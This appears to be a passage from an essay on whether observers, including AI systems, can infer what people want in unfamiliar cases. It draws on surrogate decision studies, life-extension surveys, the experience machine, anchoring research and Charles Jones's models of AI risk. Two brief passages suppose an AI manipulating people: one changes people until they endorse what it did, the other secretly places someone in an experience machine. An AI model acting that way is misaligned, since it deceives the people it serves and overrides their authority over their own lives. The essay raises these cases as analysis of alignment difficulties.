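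### When outsiders agree and are wrong

Surrogates sometimes disagree, which shows that some of them are wrong, but disagreement can't reveal a mistake they all share. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), by Jason Riis and colleagues, compared 49 dialysis patients, who depended on a machine to clean their blood because their kidneys had failed, with 49 similar healthy people. For a week, both groups carried handheld computers that prompted them to rate their mood during the day. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Yet healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be much less happy than the patients were.

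Most of this error seems to come from overlooking adaptation, or how people get used to a condition. But the healthy participants also underestimated their own everyday mood, while the patients estimated theirs quite accurately, so part of the error may come from a more general pessimism. Forty-nine patients are also too few to reliably reveal a modest difference in mood.

Many people with serious disabilities say that their lives are good, while outsiders assume they are bad. Sociologists call this wider pattern the disability paradox. Locked-in syndrome is an extreme example. People with this condition are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate only by moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients* (2011), Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to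 rate their wellbeing. Of the 91 who responded, 65 gave usable ratings, and 47 of those (72%) reported being happy.

If all 103 people without usable ratings were unhappy, only 28% of the 168 would be happy, and if all of them were happy, the figure would be 89%. People who join an association may also be doing better than those who don't, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had already died after refusing treatment. Still, the survey shows that at least some people live happily in a condition that most outsiders would expect to be unbearable. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, or needing a breathing tube, a feeding tube or constant care, to be as bad as death or worse.

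But we can't infer what these patients want from how happy they are. In the same French survey, 58% said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, while only 7% wished for euthanasia. Someone who assumed they were miserable would have expected far more of them to want to die, and even someone who knew that most were happy might have expected them to want resuscitation.

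Statistics can help predict adaptation when other people have already been through it. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health or recovery after an operation or other medical event. A typical study's best model could distinguish a patient who had a particular outcome, such as a clear improvement, from one who didn't about 77% of the time. Patients' ratings of themselves beforehand were usually the most useful information. Predictions were therefore only moderately good, even after common operations such as knee replacements.

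### Which Kate should an observer match?

Suppose Kate is healthy and says she would never want to live with locked-in syndrome. Harry and Joan agree, so all three terms in Armstrong's formula match. Ten years later she has the condition and wants to live. Harry and Joan were accurate judged against what Kate said when she was healthy, but not against what she says now.

Doctors can ask Kate what she wants while she can communicate, but they have to predict it when she can't. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting what a patient now wants for a future condition from predicting what the future person will want. Earp and colleagues describe substituted judgment as going by what a patient wanted when she was last able to decide. Alison Karasz, a researcher quoted in Relias Media's *Ongoing discussion on end-of-life care is needed*, thinks this can mislead, because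 patients often want more life-extending care at the end than they had expected to.

The best reason to go by Kate's later judgment is that she knows what the condition is like and has to live with it. But this can't be a general rule. An operation that made Kate love lettuce might also make her glad she had it, and an AI that counted any later endorsement as success could succeed by changing people until they endorsed whatever it had done. Getting used to paralysis seems different, because Kate can still reason about her life and reject it. But this distinction rests on another normative assumption, about which changes preserve a person's authority over her own life, and we can't establish it by observing her.

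A recovered patient also cannot always settle what she would have wanted while unconscious. Earp and colleagues point out that her answer may differ from the one she would have given before her illness, because the illness may have changed her.

### How stable are patients' wants?

Patients also change their minds over much shorter periods. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. The review counted any change, so patients who were asked more often had more chances to count as unstable. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

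This limits how accurate any observer can be. Suppose a patient leans towards one answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability $q$ each time. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is

$$s = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2s - 1}}{2}$$

An earlier review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients changed their preferences. If we take $s$ to be 0.7, $q$ is about 0.82. Even an observer who knew which way each patient leaned would then be right only 82% of the time, so comparing the surrogates' 68% with a perfect score would be unfair. The limit is higher if patients change their minds for reasons an observer can follow, such as a new diagnosis.

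Thinking about the question can also change the answer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five rounds of medical scenarios with an AI agent that was learning to decide for them. Nine revised at least one preference. Their lifestyle preferences stayed the same, but their goals for care and their willingness to accept pain or cost varied more. One participant lowered both of these from 5 to 1 after a scenario made resuscitation seem burdensome. At least some of these preferences seem to have been formed during the exercise, and the changes were mostly in how strongly people wanted one thing compared with another.

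### Are these cases hard because they are unfamiliar?

Someone who expects agreement to extend to far cases could reply that end-of-life decisions are hard for reasons that have little to do with novelty. Murali and colleagues found that patients' preferences changed with hopelessness, depression and misunderstandings about their prognosis. In one study, patients who began without a clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change. If a patient has no settled want, a surrogate who gives the wrong answer hasn't necessarily misread her.

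*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) also criticizes the tests themselves. It compares them to *The Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that they have distracted researchers from how surrogates really make decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues suspected that surrogates do worse in hospitals than in the tests, because they have to understand complicated medical facts while stressed and grieving.

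The reply holds for much of the evidence. The Swiss couples didn't have to imagine an unfamiliar state of health to say whether their partner would want resuscitation in their current condition, and 27% still got it wrong. But the reply doesn't explain the dialysis study, in which patients rated their mood on ordinary days and healthy people misjudged it because they didn't foresee how far they would adapt. Even an observer who judged patients' feelings correctly could be wrong about what they want, since some locked-in patients were happy but didn't want resuscitation.

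## Do people agree about options that nobody has yet had?

Nobody has yet had a treatment that slows ageing and lets the average person live to 120, so nobody can describe life after it. For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want such a treatment. Most (56%) said they would not, while 38% said they would. Yet 68% said most other people would want it. Only 27% said most people would not, which matched what the majority had said about themselves.

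So the most common judgment about what people want was one that people's own answers contradicted. The observers also agreed less closely than the 68% suggests. If we leave out the 5% who gave neither answer, two respondents picked at random would agree about the majority's wishes only 59% of the time:

$$\frac{0.68^2 + 0.27^2}{0.95^2} \approx 0.59$$

Projection can't explain the mistake. If everyone had assumed that most people shared their wishes, only 38% would have wrongly said that most people want the treatment. So at least 30% of the sample must have expected most people to want the treatment without saying that they wanted it themselves.

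### Healthy or frail at 120?

Pew deliberately didn't specify how healthy people would be at 120. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) did so in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, which asked 1,000 people, recruited online, whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When guaranteed lasting mental and physical youth, 797 chose 120 or longer, and more than half of those chose to live indefinitely. When guaranteed only one kind of youth, most chose 85. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, 74% wanted to reach 120 if guaranteed good health, and 57% without that guarantee.

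This could explain part of Pew's result. Harry may refuse the treatment because he pictures himself spending 30 years in a nursing home, but assume that other people picture 30 more years of playing tennis. Donner and colleagues suggested checking whether people expect others to stay healthier than themselves. If Pew's respondents imagined a healthy old age when they guessed what most people would choose, their guess fits what people say they want for themselves when they are promised good health.

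When a treatment doesn't exist yet, people know only the features that someone has described, and each person fills in the rest. So people who disagree about the treatment may be imagining different things. Nobody has shown that they are, but the possibility makes it harder to call any of them wrong. By contrast, two people who disagree about whether a friend would enjoy a holiday in Spain can look up what Spain is like.

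### Is novelty the cause?

People misjudge the majority on familiar matters too. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published surveys of Princeton undergraduates about drinking on campus. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs psychology experiments to test AI agents as participants, describes three of the surveys. In the first, 132 students rated their own comfort with campus drinking and that of the average student. On average, they rated themselves as less comfortable than others. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately have doubts and each assumes that the others don't.

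These students saw one another drink every week, so novelty did not cause their mistake. Watching behaviour may even have caused it, since a student who drinks to fit in looks the same as one who enjoys it. Over a semester, the men's attitudes also shifted towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, so a shared mistake about what people want can apparently become a little more accurate because people adapt to it.

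Shane Frederick found a similar pattern with prices. According to *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay* (2011), people overestimated what others would pay for goods by about 40%. The bias appeared for chocolate truffles and books, and also for a trip to the moon and a magic pill that teaches French. But it disappeared when people "paid" by sharpening pencils, so Frederick thought people were misjudging how others feel about spending money. That would not explain an error about living to 120, because Pew didn't mention a price.

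A broader explanation fits better. *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others* (Jung, Moon and Nelson, 2020) reports 12 studies with 17,594 participants, which found that people overestimate others' preferences as well as what others would pay. *Overestimating the Valuations of Others*, the abstract of a talk on this research, proposes that this happens because people judge others' preferences by the core of an experience, meaning whether it is good or bad. On this account, people assume that others want more life because more life is good, but when they consider the treatment for themselves, they also think of arthritis and outliving their friends.

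To find out whether novelty adds anything, researchers would have to compare two gaps. For each option, the gap is

$$G = \text{predicted share who want it} - \text{actual share who want it}$$

and the effect of novelty is $G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{familiar}}$. Suppose people overestimate demand for a life-extending treatment by 25 percentage points, and demand for a hip replacement by 20. Novelty could then account for about five points of the error, not 25. The options would have to be about equally popular, because people can't overestimate by much when nearly everyone wants something. They should also be about equally controversial. In the Pew Research Center survey, 58% called life-extending treatments fundamentally unnatural, and someone who refuses on principle may wrongly assume that others have fewer principles.

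We can't get the first term of the formula from Pew's question, because a respondent who thought 51% of people would want the treatment gave the same answer as one who thought 95% would. Frederick's research covered both real and imaginary goods, but the published summary gives only the average bias, so we can't tell whether the bias was larger for imaginary goods than for real ones.

### Newer surveys

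Most of the newer surveys measure people's own wishes, which depend heavily on the details. In Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill* (2021), about a third of some 900 American adults said they would take a pill to live forever, 42% said they wouldn't and a quarter were unsure. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reported that 61% of 1,000 American adults would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, but only 42% would use the most popular method, a daily pill to reprogramme their cells, even if regulators had approved it. An observer who knew that someone wanted to stay young could therefore still be wrong about whether that person would take the pill.

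Opinions about brain implants show the same split. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78% of American adults said they would not want a chip that helped them process information, but 77% favoured using chips to help paralysed people move. Six in ten also thought most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread. This is close to a judgment about what others want, but people can feel pressure to do things they don't want to do.

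Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) came closer still in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*. In two experiments with more than 2,300 German participants, they measured people's intention to use a brain-computer interface and a "societal" intention, which combines what people expect others to do with what they think others should do. Someone who disapproves of the devices but expects them to sell well has no clear way to answer the societal questions. Both measures depended strongly on whether participants found the technology morally acceptable, so people may be partly reporting their own approval when they answer for society.

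People may also form some of these wants while answering the survey. In *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, people expressed more willingness to use brain stimulation as a treatment when they had first judged whether it was morally acceptable. An observer's prediction of someone's answer could therefore be right for one order of questions and wrong for the other.

### Would you plug into the machine?

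Philosophers have collected better evidence about an imaginary technology. In 1974, Robert Nozick described a machine that would give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use the machine, and many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

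Most people refuse to enter the experience machine when someone describes it as Nozick did. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 of 79 students preferred reality. But Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010, asking students to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine and to choose whether to leave. Other researchers later changed other details of the scenario.

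| Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| You are in reality and can plug in (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| You are in the machine, and your real life is in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| You are in the machine, and your real life is a millionaire's in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger has lived half his life in each, and the machine is far more enjoyable (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
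| The same stranger would be equally happy in either (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

The 87% figure is the most famous, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats it as a sign of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. But it is a poor test of that bias, because hardly anyone wants to go to prison. The millionaire scenario is better evidence, since half the students would rather stay in a machine than be rich in Monaco. However, each group had only 24 students, and De Brigard never gave them Nozick's original question. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug in.

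The stranger, whom Weijers called Boris, is useful here because everyone was judging the same person. They judged what was best for him, though, which isn't quite the same as what he wants. When the machine offered Boris much more pleasure, two participants picked at random would have agreed about half the time, no more than by chance. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) removed the difference in pleasure, and the figure rose to 82%. The machine was just as strange in both versions, but people disagreed more when Boris had to give up one good thing to get another, as Harry and Joan did when pleasure and approval no longer went together.

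The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But when asked to explain their choices, only one of the 73 people who chose reality said that it made no difference. A more serious limit is that the two lives were otherwise equal, so even a slight preference for reality would decide the choice. The participants agreed that reality makes a life better, but they may have disagreed about how much.

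Weijers (2018) calculated in *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a talk, that people were 12 percentage points more likely to recommend the machine to a stranger than to choose it for themselves. The difference is modest and the samples were small, but Pew's result on life extension is in the same direction. People seem more willing to say that others want new technology than to admit wanting it themselves.

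### A bias or a want?

If Kate would refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it, Harry might conclude that she wants to keep the life she has. Joan might say that Kate really wants reality, or pleasure, but that fear of change stops her from choosing it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here because both accounts fit everything Kate would do.

Some evidence supports Harry. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people in De Brigard's scenarios may stay because they would lose their relationships if they left. Weijers tested the importance of relationships with two groups. He offered 140 people a place in a machine, and 42% thought they should accept. He offered the same machine to another 101 people, but told them that their family and friends had all moved into separate machines, so they would lose contact with them whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68% thought they should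 accept. Many of the people who seemed to value reality may therefore have valued contact with their family and friends.

Others were not considering the option the researchers had described. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either ignored part of the scenario or imagined something that wasn't in it, compared with 39% of other people. An observer has to know which machine Kate is picturing, as well as what she wants, to predict what she will say.

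An AI with power over Kate's circumstances could also decide whether she starts inside or outside the machine. It could offer her the machine and record a sincere refusal, or put her inside without telling her and later record an equally sincere wish to stay.

### Experiences that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to expect problems even if everyone pictures the same option. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not learn any other way, such as the taste of a durian. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Having a first child can do both, and so would becoming a vampire, her best-known example.

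Suppose someone offers to turn Kate into a vampire. She would normally choose by imagining each life and asking which she would value more. Paul argues that she can't do this, because she has no way of knowing what it is like to be a vampire. Even if she could find out, she would still have to decide which set of preferences should count, because she now loves sunshine and finds blood disgusting, but as a vampire she would feel the opposite. Her vampire friends all say they are delighted, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

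Harry can't settle the question for Kate. If he has never been a vampire, he doesn't know what it is like either. If he is one, he knows what it is like, but not whether the choice should depend on her present or future preferences.

Paul's argument is about how to choose rationally, and it doesn't imply that Kate wants nothing. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replied in 2015 that someone can reasonably decide not to have children without knowing what parenthood would be like, because she cares about other things and doesn't want to come to care about them less. In the same way, Kate may be quite sure that she doesn't want to kill people for food, however good it tastes, and observers could agree about that. Paul's argument is strongest for options whose value depends mostly on how they feel, which is also where de Font-Reaulx's value-to-value inference is weakest.

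Richard Pettigrew accepts that people can't imagine such experiences but denies that this prevents them from choosing rationally. In a 2015 paper, he treats Kate's ignorance of her own future values like any other uncertainty. If $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ are the ways she might turn out to value an option $a$, its expected value is

$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(u_j)\,u_j(a)$$

For example, Kate might think there is a 70% chance that she would value a bat's echolocation at 10, and a 30% chance that she would hate it and value it at −15. She can then calculate its expected value as $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$ without imagining what it is like, and she should accept it if staying as she is counts as 0.

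Paul answers that a person who chooses this way relies on statistics about others instead of her own view of her future, and so gives up some authorship of her life. This may trouble Kate, but it is less of a problem for Harry, who has to judge her from the outside anyway. His difficulty is finding evidence for the 70% estimate, because he can't ask people who have had echolocation installed, as prospective parents can ask other parents. Nobody has had it yet. If Joan puts the chance at 50%, she gets an expected value of −2.5 and concludes that Kate should refuse.

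Pettigrew deals with changing preferences in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Take the operation that makes lettuce taste better than cake. Suppose that Kate now values having it at −10, that she would value it at 30 afterwards, and that we ignore her past selves. With a weight of $w$ on her future self, the total is

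$$-10(1-w) + 30w = 40w - 10$$

which is positive if $w$ is more than a quarter. Harry and Joan would therefore agree if they both gave Kate's future self a weight of a half, or even a third. But the calculation doesn't tell them what weight to use, and watching Kate won't either. It also assumes that they can measure her present and future enthusiasm on one scale.

### One stranger's report

Once somebody has tried a new option, other people can predict much more easily how much they will enjoy it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this with five-minute speed dates in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. According to Time magazine, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile listing details such as his home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy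 her own date with him, then went on it.

The women who saw only the number made more accurate predictions. So did students in a second experiment, who predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. The first experiment had 25 participants and the second had 88. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) put the improvement at 30 to 60 percent. Yet participants and independent judges expected the description to be more useful than the stranger's reaction. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, the researchers later replicated the result in Korea and found that reports from friends were no more useful than reports from strangers, although people expected friends' reports to be more useful.

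A simple model shows why so little information can help so much. Suppose each woman's enjoyment is the sum of the man's general appeal, which is the same for everyone, and her own taste, which typically shifts her rating by 10 points. If Kate uses Joan's rating as her prediction, both women's tastes add to the error, which is typically $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$ points. If Kate would be off by 20 points when she imagines the date, she should trust Joan's rating instead. Ratings from a thousand women would reduce the error only to about 10 points, because Kate's own taste would still be unknown, so the first rating provides most of the benefit.

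Until someone has tried the experience and reported on it, Kate has only the description. Harry and Joan can look for reports on similar experiences, but they then have to agree on which ones are similar, and people judge similarity differently.

The first reports on a radical technology may also be less useful than a rating of a speed date. The first volunteers are unlikely to be typical. In Weijers's survey, people who were more interested in virtual reality were more likely to say they should plug into the machine. The technology may even change its users' tastes, as becoming a vampire would, whereas a five-minute date leaves a woman's tastes as they were. A report from inside Nozick's machine would be even less useful. The user could say that her life was wonderful, but she wouldn't know that it wasn't real, and its unreality was the reason other people refused to plug in.

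## Do people agree when a trade-off has no precedent?

Some far cases involve only things Kate has already experienced. She knows what it is like to be alive and what money can buy, and she often takes small risks to save time or earn more. But nobody has ever offered her a hundred times her income in exchange for a substantial chance of dying tomorrow. To predict her answer, Harry and Joan have to extrapolate from the small trades she already makes.

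### A pay rise that might kill

Suppose Kate's income is now 1. Harry and Joan agree that being alive with that income is worth 6 to her, and being dead is worth 0. They also agree that she would like more money, but that each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before. They disagree only about how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls. If her income rises to $c$, Harry thinks her life improves by $\ln c$, the natural logarithm of $c$, while Joan thinks it improves by $1 - 1/c$.

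Now someone offers Kate the higher income along with a probability $p$ of immediate death. She should accept if $(1-p)(6 + \text{gain})$ is more than 6, so the largest risk she would take is

$$p = \frac{\text{gain}}{6 + \text{gain}}$$

For a 10% pay rise, Harry puts the gain at 0.0953 and Joan puts it at 0.0909.

| Kate's new income | Gain (Harry) | Gain (Joan) | Largest risk (Harry) | Largest risk (Joan) |
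|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as much | 0.095 | 0.091 | 1.56% | 1.49% |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.50 | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 1 | any risk short of certain death | 14.3% |

For a 10% pay rise, Harry and Joan disagree about what Kate would do only if the risk is between 1.49% and 1.56%, so they would need to see her consider a risk in that range to find out which of them is right. For a 1% pay rise, the highest risks they think she would accept differ by less than one chance in 100,000. But if her income would rise a hundredfold, they disagree about every risk between 14% and 43%.

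The two formulas are close at first because they start at the same point with the same slope. For a small rise of $x$, they differ by only about $x^2/2$. Further out, Harry's formula adds another 2.3 for every tenfold rise, however rich Kate already is, while Joan's never reaches 1. Harry and Joan cared about different things when he judged Kate's life by pleasure and she judged it by approval, but here they agree about what Kate wants and about how she would make every small trade.

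They could also both be wrong. Even Joan thinks Kate would play Russian roulette with an eight-chamber revolver for ten times her income. Many people would presumably refuse, and if Kate is one of them, neither formula describes her.

### Growth against extinction

These formulas and the figure of 6 come from the economist Charles Jones. An American life is typically valued at about $10 million. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

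Each year of AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction, so another year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years' consumption (10% divided by 1%). By Harry's formula, a year of life is worth $6 + \ln c$ years' consumption, which reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. By Joan's formula, it is worth $7c - 1$ years' consumption, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

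If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold falls from 10 to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so both formulas imply that the society should never start. Jones chose the risks only for illustration, but the example shows that observers can agree about an unprecedented trade-off when the risk is high enough.

In a second model, Jones replaced the annual risk with a single risk at the start, after which consumption would grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. He also considered an AI that halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100.

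| How quickly extra money loses value | Largest risk for faster growth | Largest risk for faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Almost as in Harry's formula | 35% | 57% |
| As in Joan's formula | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster than in Joan's formula | 1.9% | 27% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than two when only money is at stake, but they nearly match when people would also live longer. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of death. Someone judging whether Kate would risk her life for a longer one can largely ignore how much she likes money, but has to know how much she cares about the distant future. In a version where AI immediately makes consumption infinite and halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the limit under Joan's formula from 30% to 91%.

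Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people see these differently. So Harry and Joan could agree exactly about how much Kate wants to live and still disagree about how much she wants humanity to continue after her death.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the scenarios he considered, spending at least 1% of national output each year to reduce AI risk was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations.

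Harry and Joan would find this question easier. To remove a 1% risk of death, Kate would permanently give up 5.8% of her income according to Harry's formula and 5.7% according to Joan's. They would disagree only about drastic sacrifices. To remove a 50% risk, she would give up 95% of her income according to Harry and 75% according to Joan.

### Does Kate have a rate of exchange?

The calculations assume that Kate has a definite rate at which she would trade money for risk, and that Harry and Joan only have to find it. Experiments on much smaller trades suggest that people partly construct their rates when asked.

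Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked how much money they would need to hear it again. The sound had no market price, but everyone had just heard it, so they knew what they were agreeing to. Before naming a price, some participants said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others said whether they would for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds.

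People still consistently asked for more money to hear the sound for longer. Across all the groups, they asked for an average of 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 cents for thirty seconds and 66 cents for a minute. But the level they started from was partly arbitrary. An observer who saw only one group's prices could easily mistake their orderly pattern for a settled preference.

Agreement between people could be just as misleading. In another experiment, 53 students bid against one another in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids within each group moved closer together, but the price they converged on depended on an arbitrary question, which had set a high anchor for some groups and a low one for others. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups.

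### How well has anchoring held up?

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the main sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who had considered the higher price asked for 29% more than those who had considered the lower one, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the original experiment, the difference was 50%, but the original data had been lost, which made a precise comparison difficult. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new results were too noisy to distinguish between no effect and a sizable one.

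Researchers have tested anchoring more often with ordinary goods. In the original study, 55 business students considered buying products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The fifth of students with the highest numbers were then willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest were willing to pay $16. A later attempt to replicate the result with 78 students found no significant effect for any of six products. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found clear anchoring in new experiments with 392 students, with effects near the middle of the range reported in earlier studies.

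*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results on all kinds of judgments and found a large average effect, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had something to gain from answering well. Both conditions applied to the keyboard experiment, so anchoring probably affects prices, but less than the difference between $16 and $56 suggests.

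The anchors did not seem to change how people ranked things. More than 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, whatever their social security numbers. In a version of the sound experiment with 90 students, participants ranked the sound among 11 annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. The anchor changed the payment they asked for hearing the sound but had no detectable effect on its rank. Trouble converting dislike into money may not fully explain the anchoring because, as Maniadis and colleagues point out, a further experiment by Ariely's team found it even when people traded one experience directly for another. Harry and Joan need a rate of exchange, but people seem to know the order of their wants better than the rates at which they would exchange them.

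### How much for 200,000 birds?

People also sometimes offer to pay about the same amount for very different quantities of a good. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups of people at shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this scope insensitivity. The oil company Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* caused a huge spill in 1989, and it stood to benefit if such surveys looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the team carried out the studies.

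Suppose Harry learns that Kate would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds. He might work out that a bird is worth four cents to her and predict that she would pay $8,000 to save 200,000. Joan might predict that Kate would still pay about $80. If Kate answered like the people in the survey, Joan's prediction would be closer, although it implies that the additional 198,000 birds are worth almost nothing to Kate.

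One explanation is that Kate is mainly paying for the satisfaction of helping, which economists call a warm glow. She would then have a fairly stable desire to contribute, rather than a desire to save a particular number of birds. An AI that inferred a price per bird would be wrong about what she wanted.

Not every survey has this problem. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a review of 59 studies in which different groups valued different amounts of something people care about but don't use. Answers rose with the amount in 32 of the studies and failed to rise in the other 27.

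### Trade-offs people refuse to make

People may have no rate for some trade-offs because they think it is wrong to set one. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's life-saving operation or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time. Tetlock and colleagues call the first choice a taboo trade-off because it weighs a sacred value, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money.

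Observers could agree very closely about such a case. Harry and Joan may both be certain that Kate would refuse to say how much money a child's life is worth. But the hospital still needs a budget, and it can't set one based on their agreement. An AI that took Kate's refusal literally might conclude that no amount of money could outweigh the smallest risk to a child. Yet parents who would be horrified by the hospital question still accept a small risk to their children when they drive them to the cinema.

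In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They think having an AI learn a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Kate may be willing to weigh a salary against a commute this way. She has more reason to refuse in Jones's example, because everyone else's lives are also at risk.

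### Could better questions reveal a stable want?

Someone who believes that people have stable underlying wants can reply that these experiments asked participants to price unfamiliar things with little help, and that better questions might produce better answers. Chung tested this by showing people a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon rainforest, on video or in virtual reality, that ended with satellite views of two conservation programmes, one protecting 20% of the forest and the other 50%. In both formats, people would pay nearly 0.6% more for a 1% larger programme, so they would pay about 1.7 times as much to protect two and a half times the area. Chung also cites research in which people who knew more about the environment better distinguished between larger and smaller programmes.

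These results suggest that poor presentation causes some of the insensitivity. But each of Chung's participants valued both programmes, so they could make their second answer consistent with their first. The people who listened to the unpleasant sound also kept their later answers consistent with their first, although their starting level was partly arbitrary. A harder test would be to show the improved presentation to separate groups and ask each about only one programme.

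Harry and Joan could also ask Kate to imagine a gamble that is equally likely to double her income for life or cut it permanently, and ask how large a cut she would accept. She would accept a cut of up to a half under Harry's formula, but only up to a third under Joan's. These answers are easy to tell apart, and Kate doesn't have to imagine either death or enormous wealth. If one curve describes all her choices, a few questions like this could show whether Harry or Joan is right about the hundredfold rise.

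That is a big assumption, though. People's choices between lotteries have poorly predicted how much risk they take in more realistic dilemmas. Kate's choices might also fit Harry's formula until her income doubles, and then she might lose interest in money much faster than he expects.

Asking Kate directly what risk of death she would accept avoids the first problem, but anchoring could affect her answer. Harry thinks she would accept a 10.4% risk to double her income, about a third higher than Joan's figure of 7.7%. In the original sound experiment, a different opening question raised people's prices by half. If anchors affected Kate's answers about risk as strongly, an arbitrary opening question could decide whether she seemed to fit Harry's formula or Joan's. The formulas differ far more for a hundredfold rise in income, but Kate has even less experience to draw on in that case.

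### When there is no answer to find

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer often has a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. If the asking price is outside the range, the decision is easy. If it is inside, the buyer still chooses somehow and then treats that choice as a precedent.

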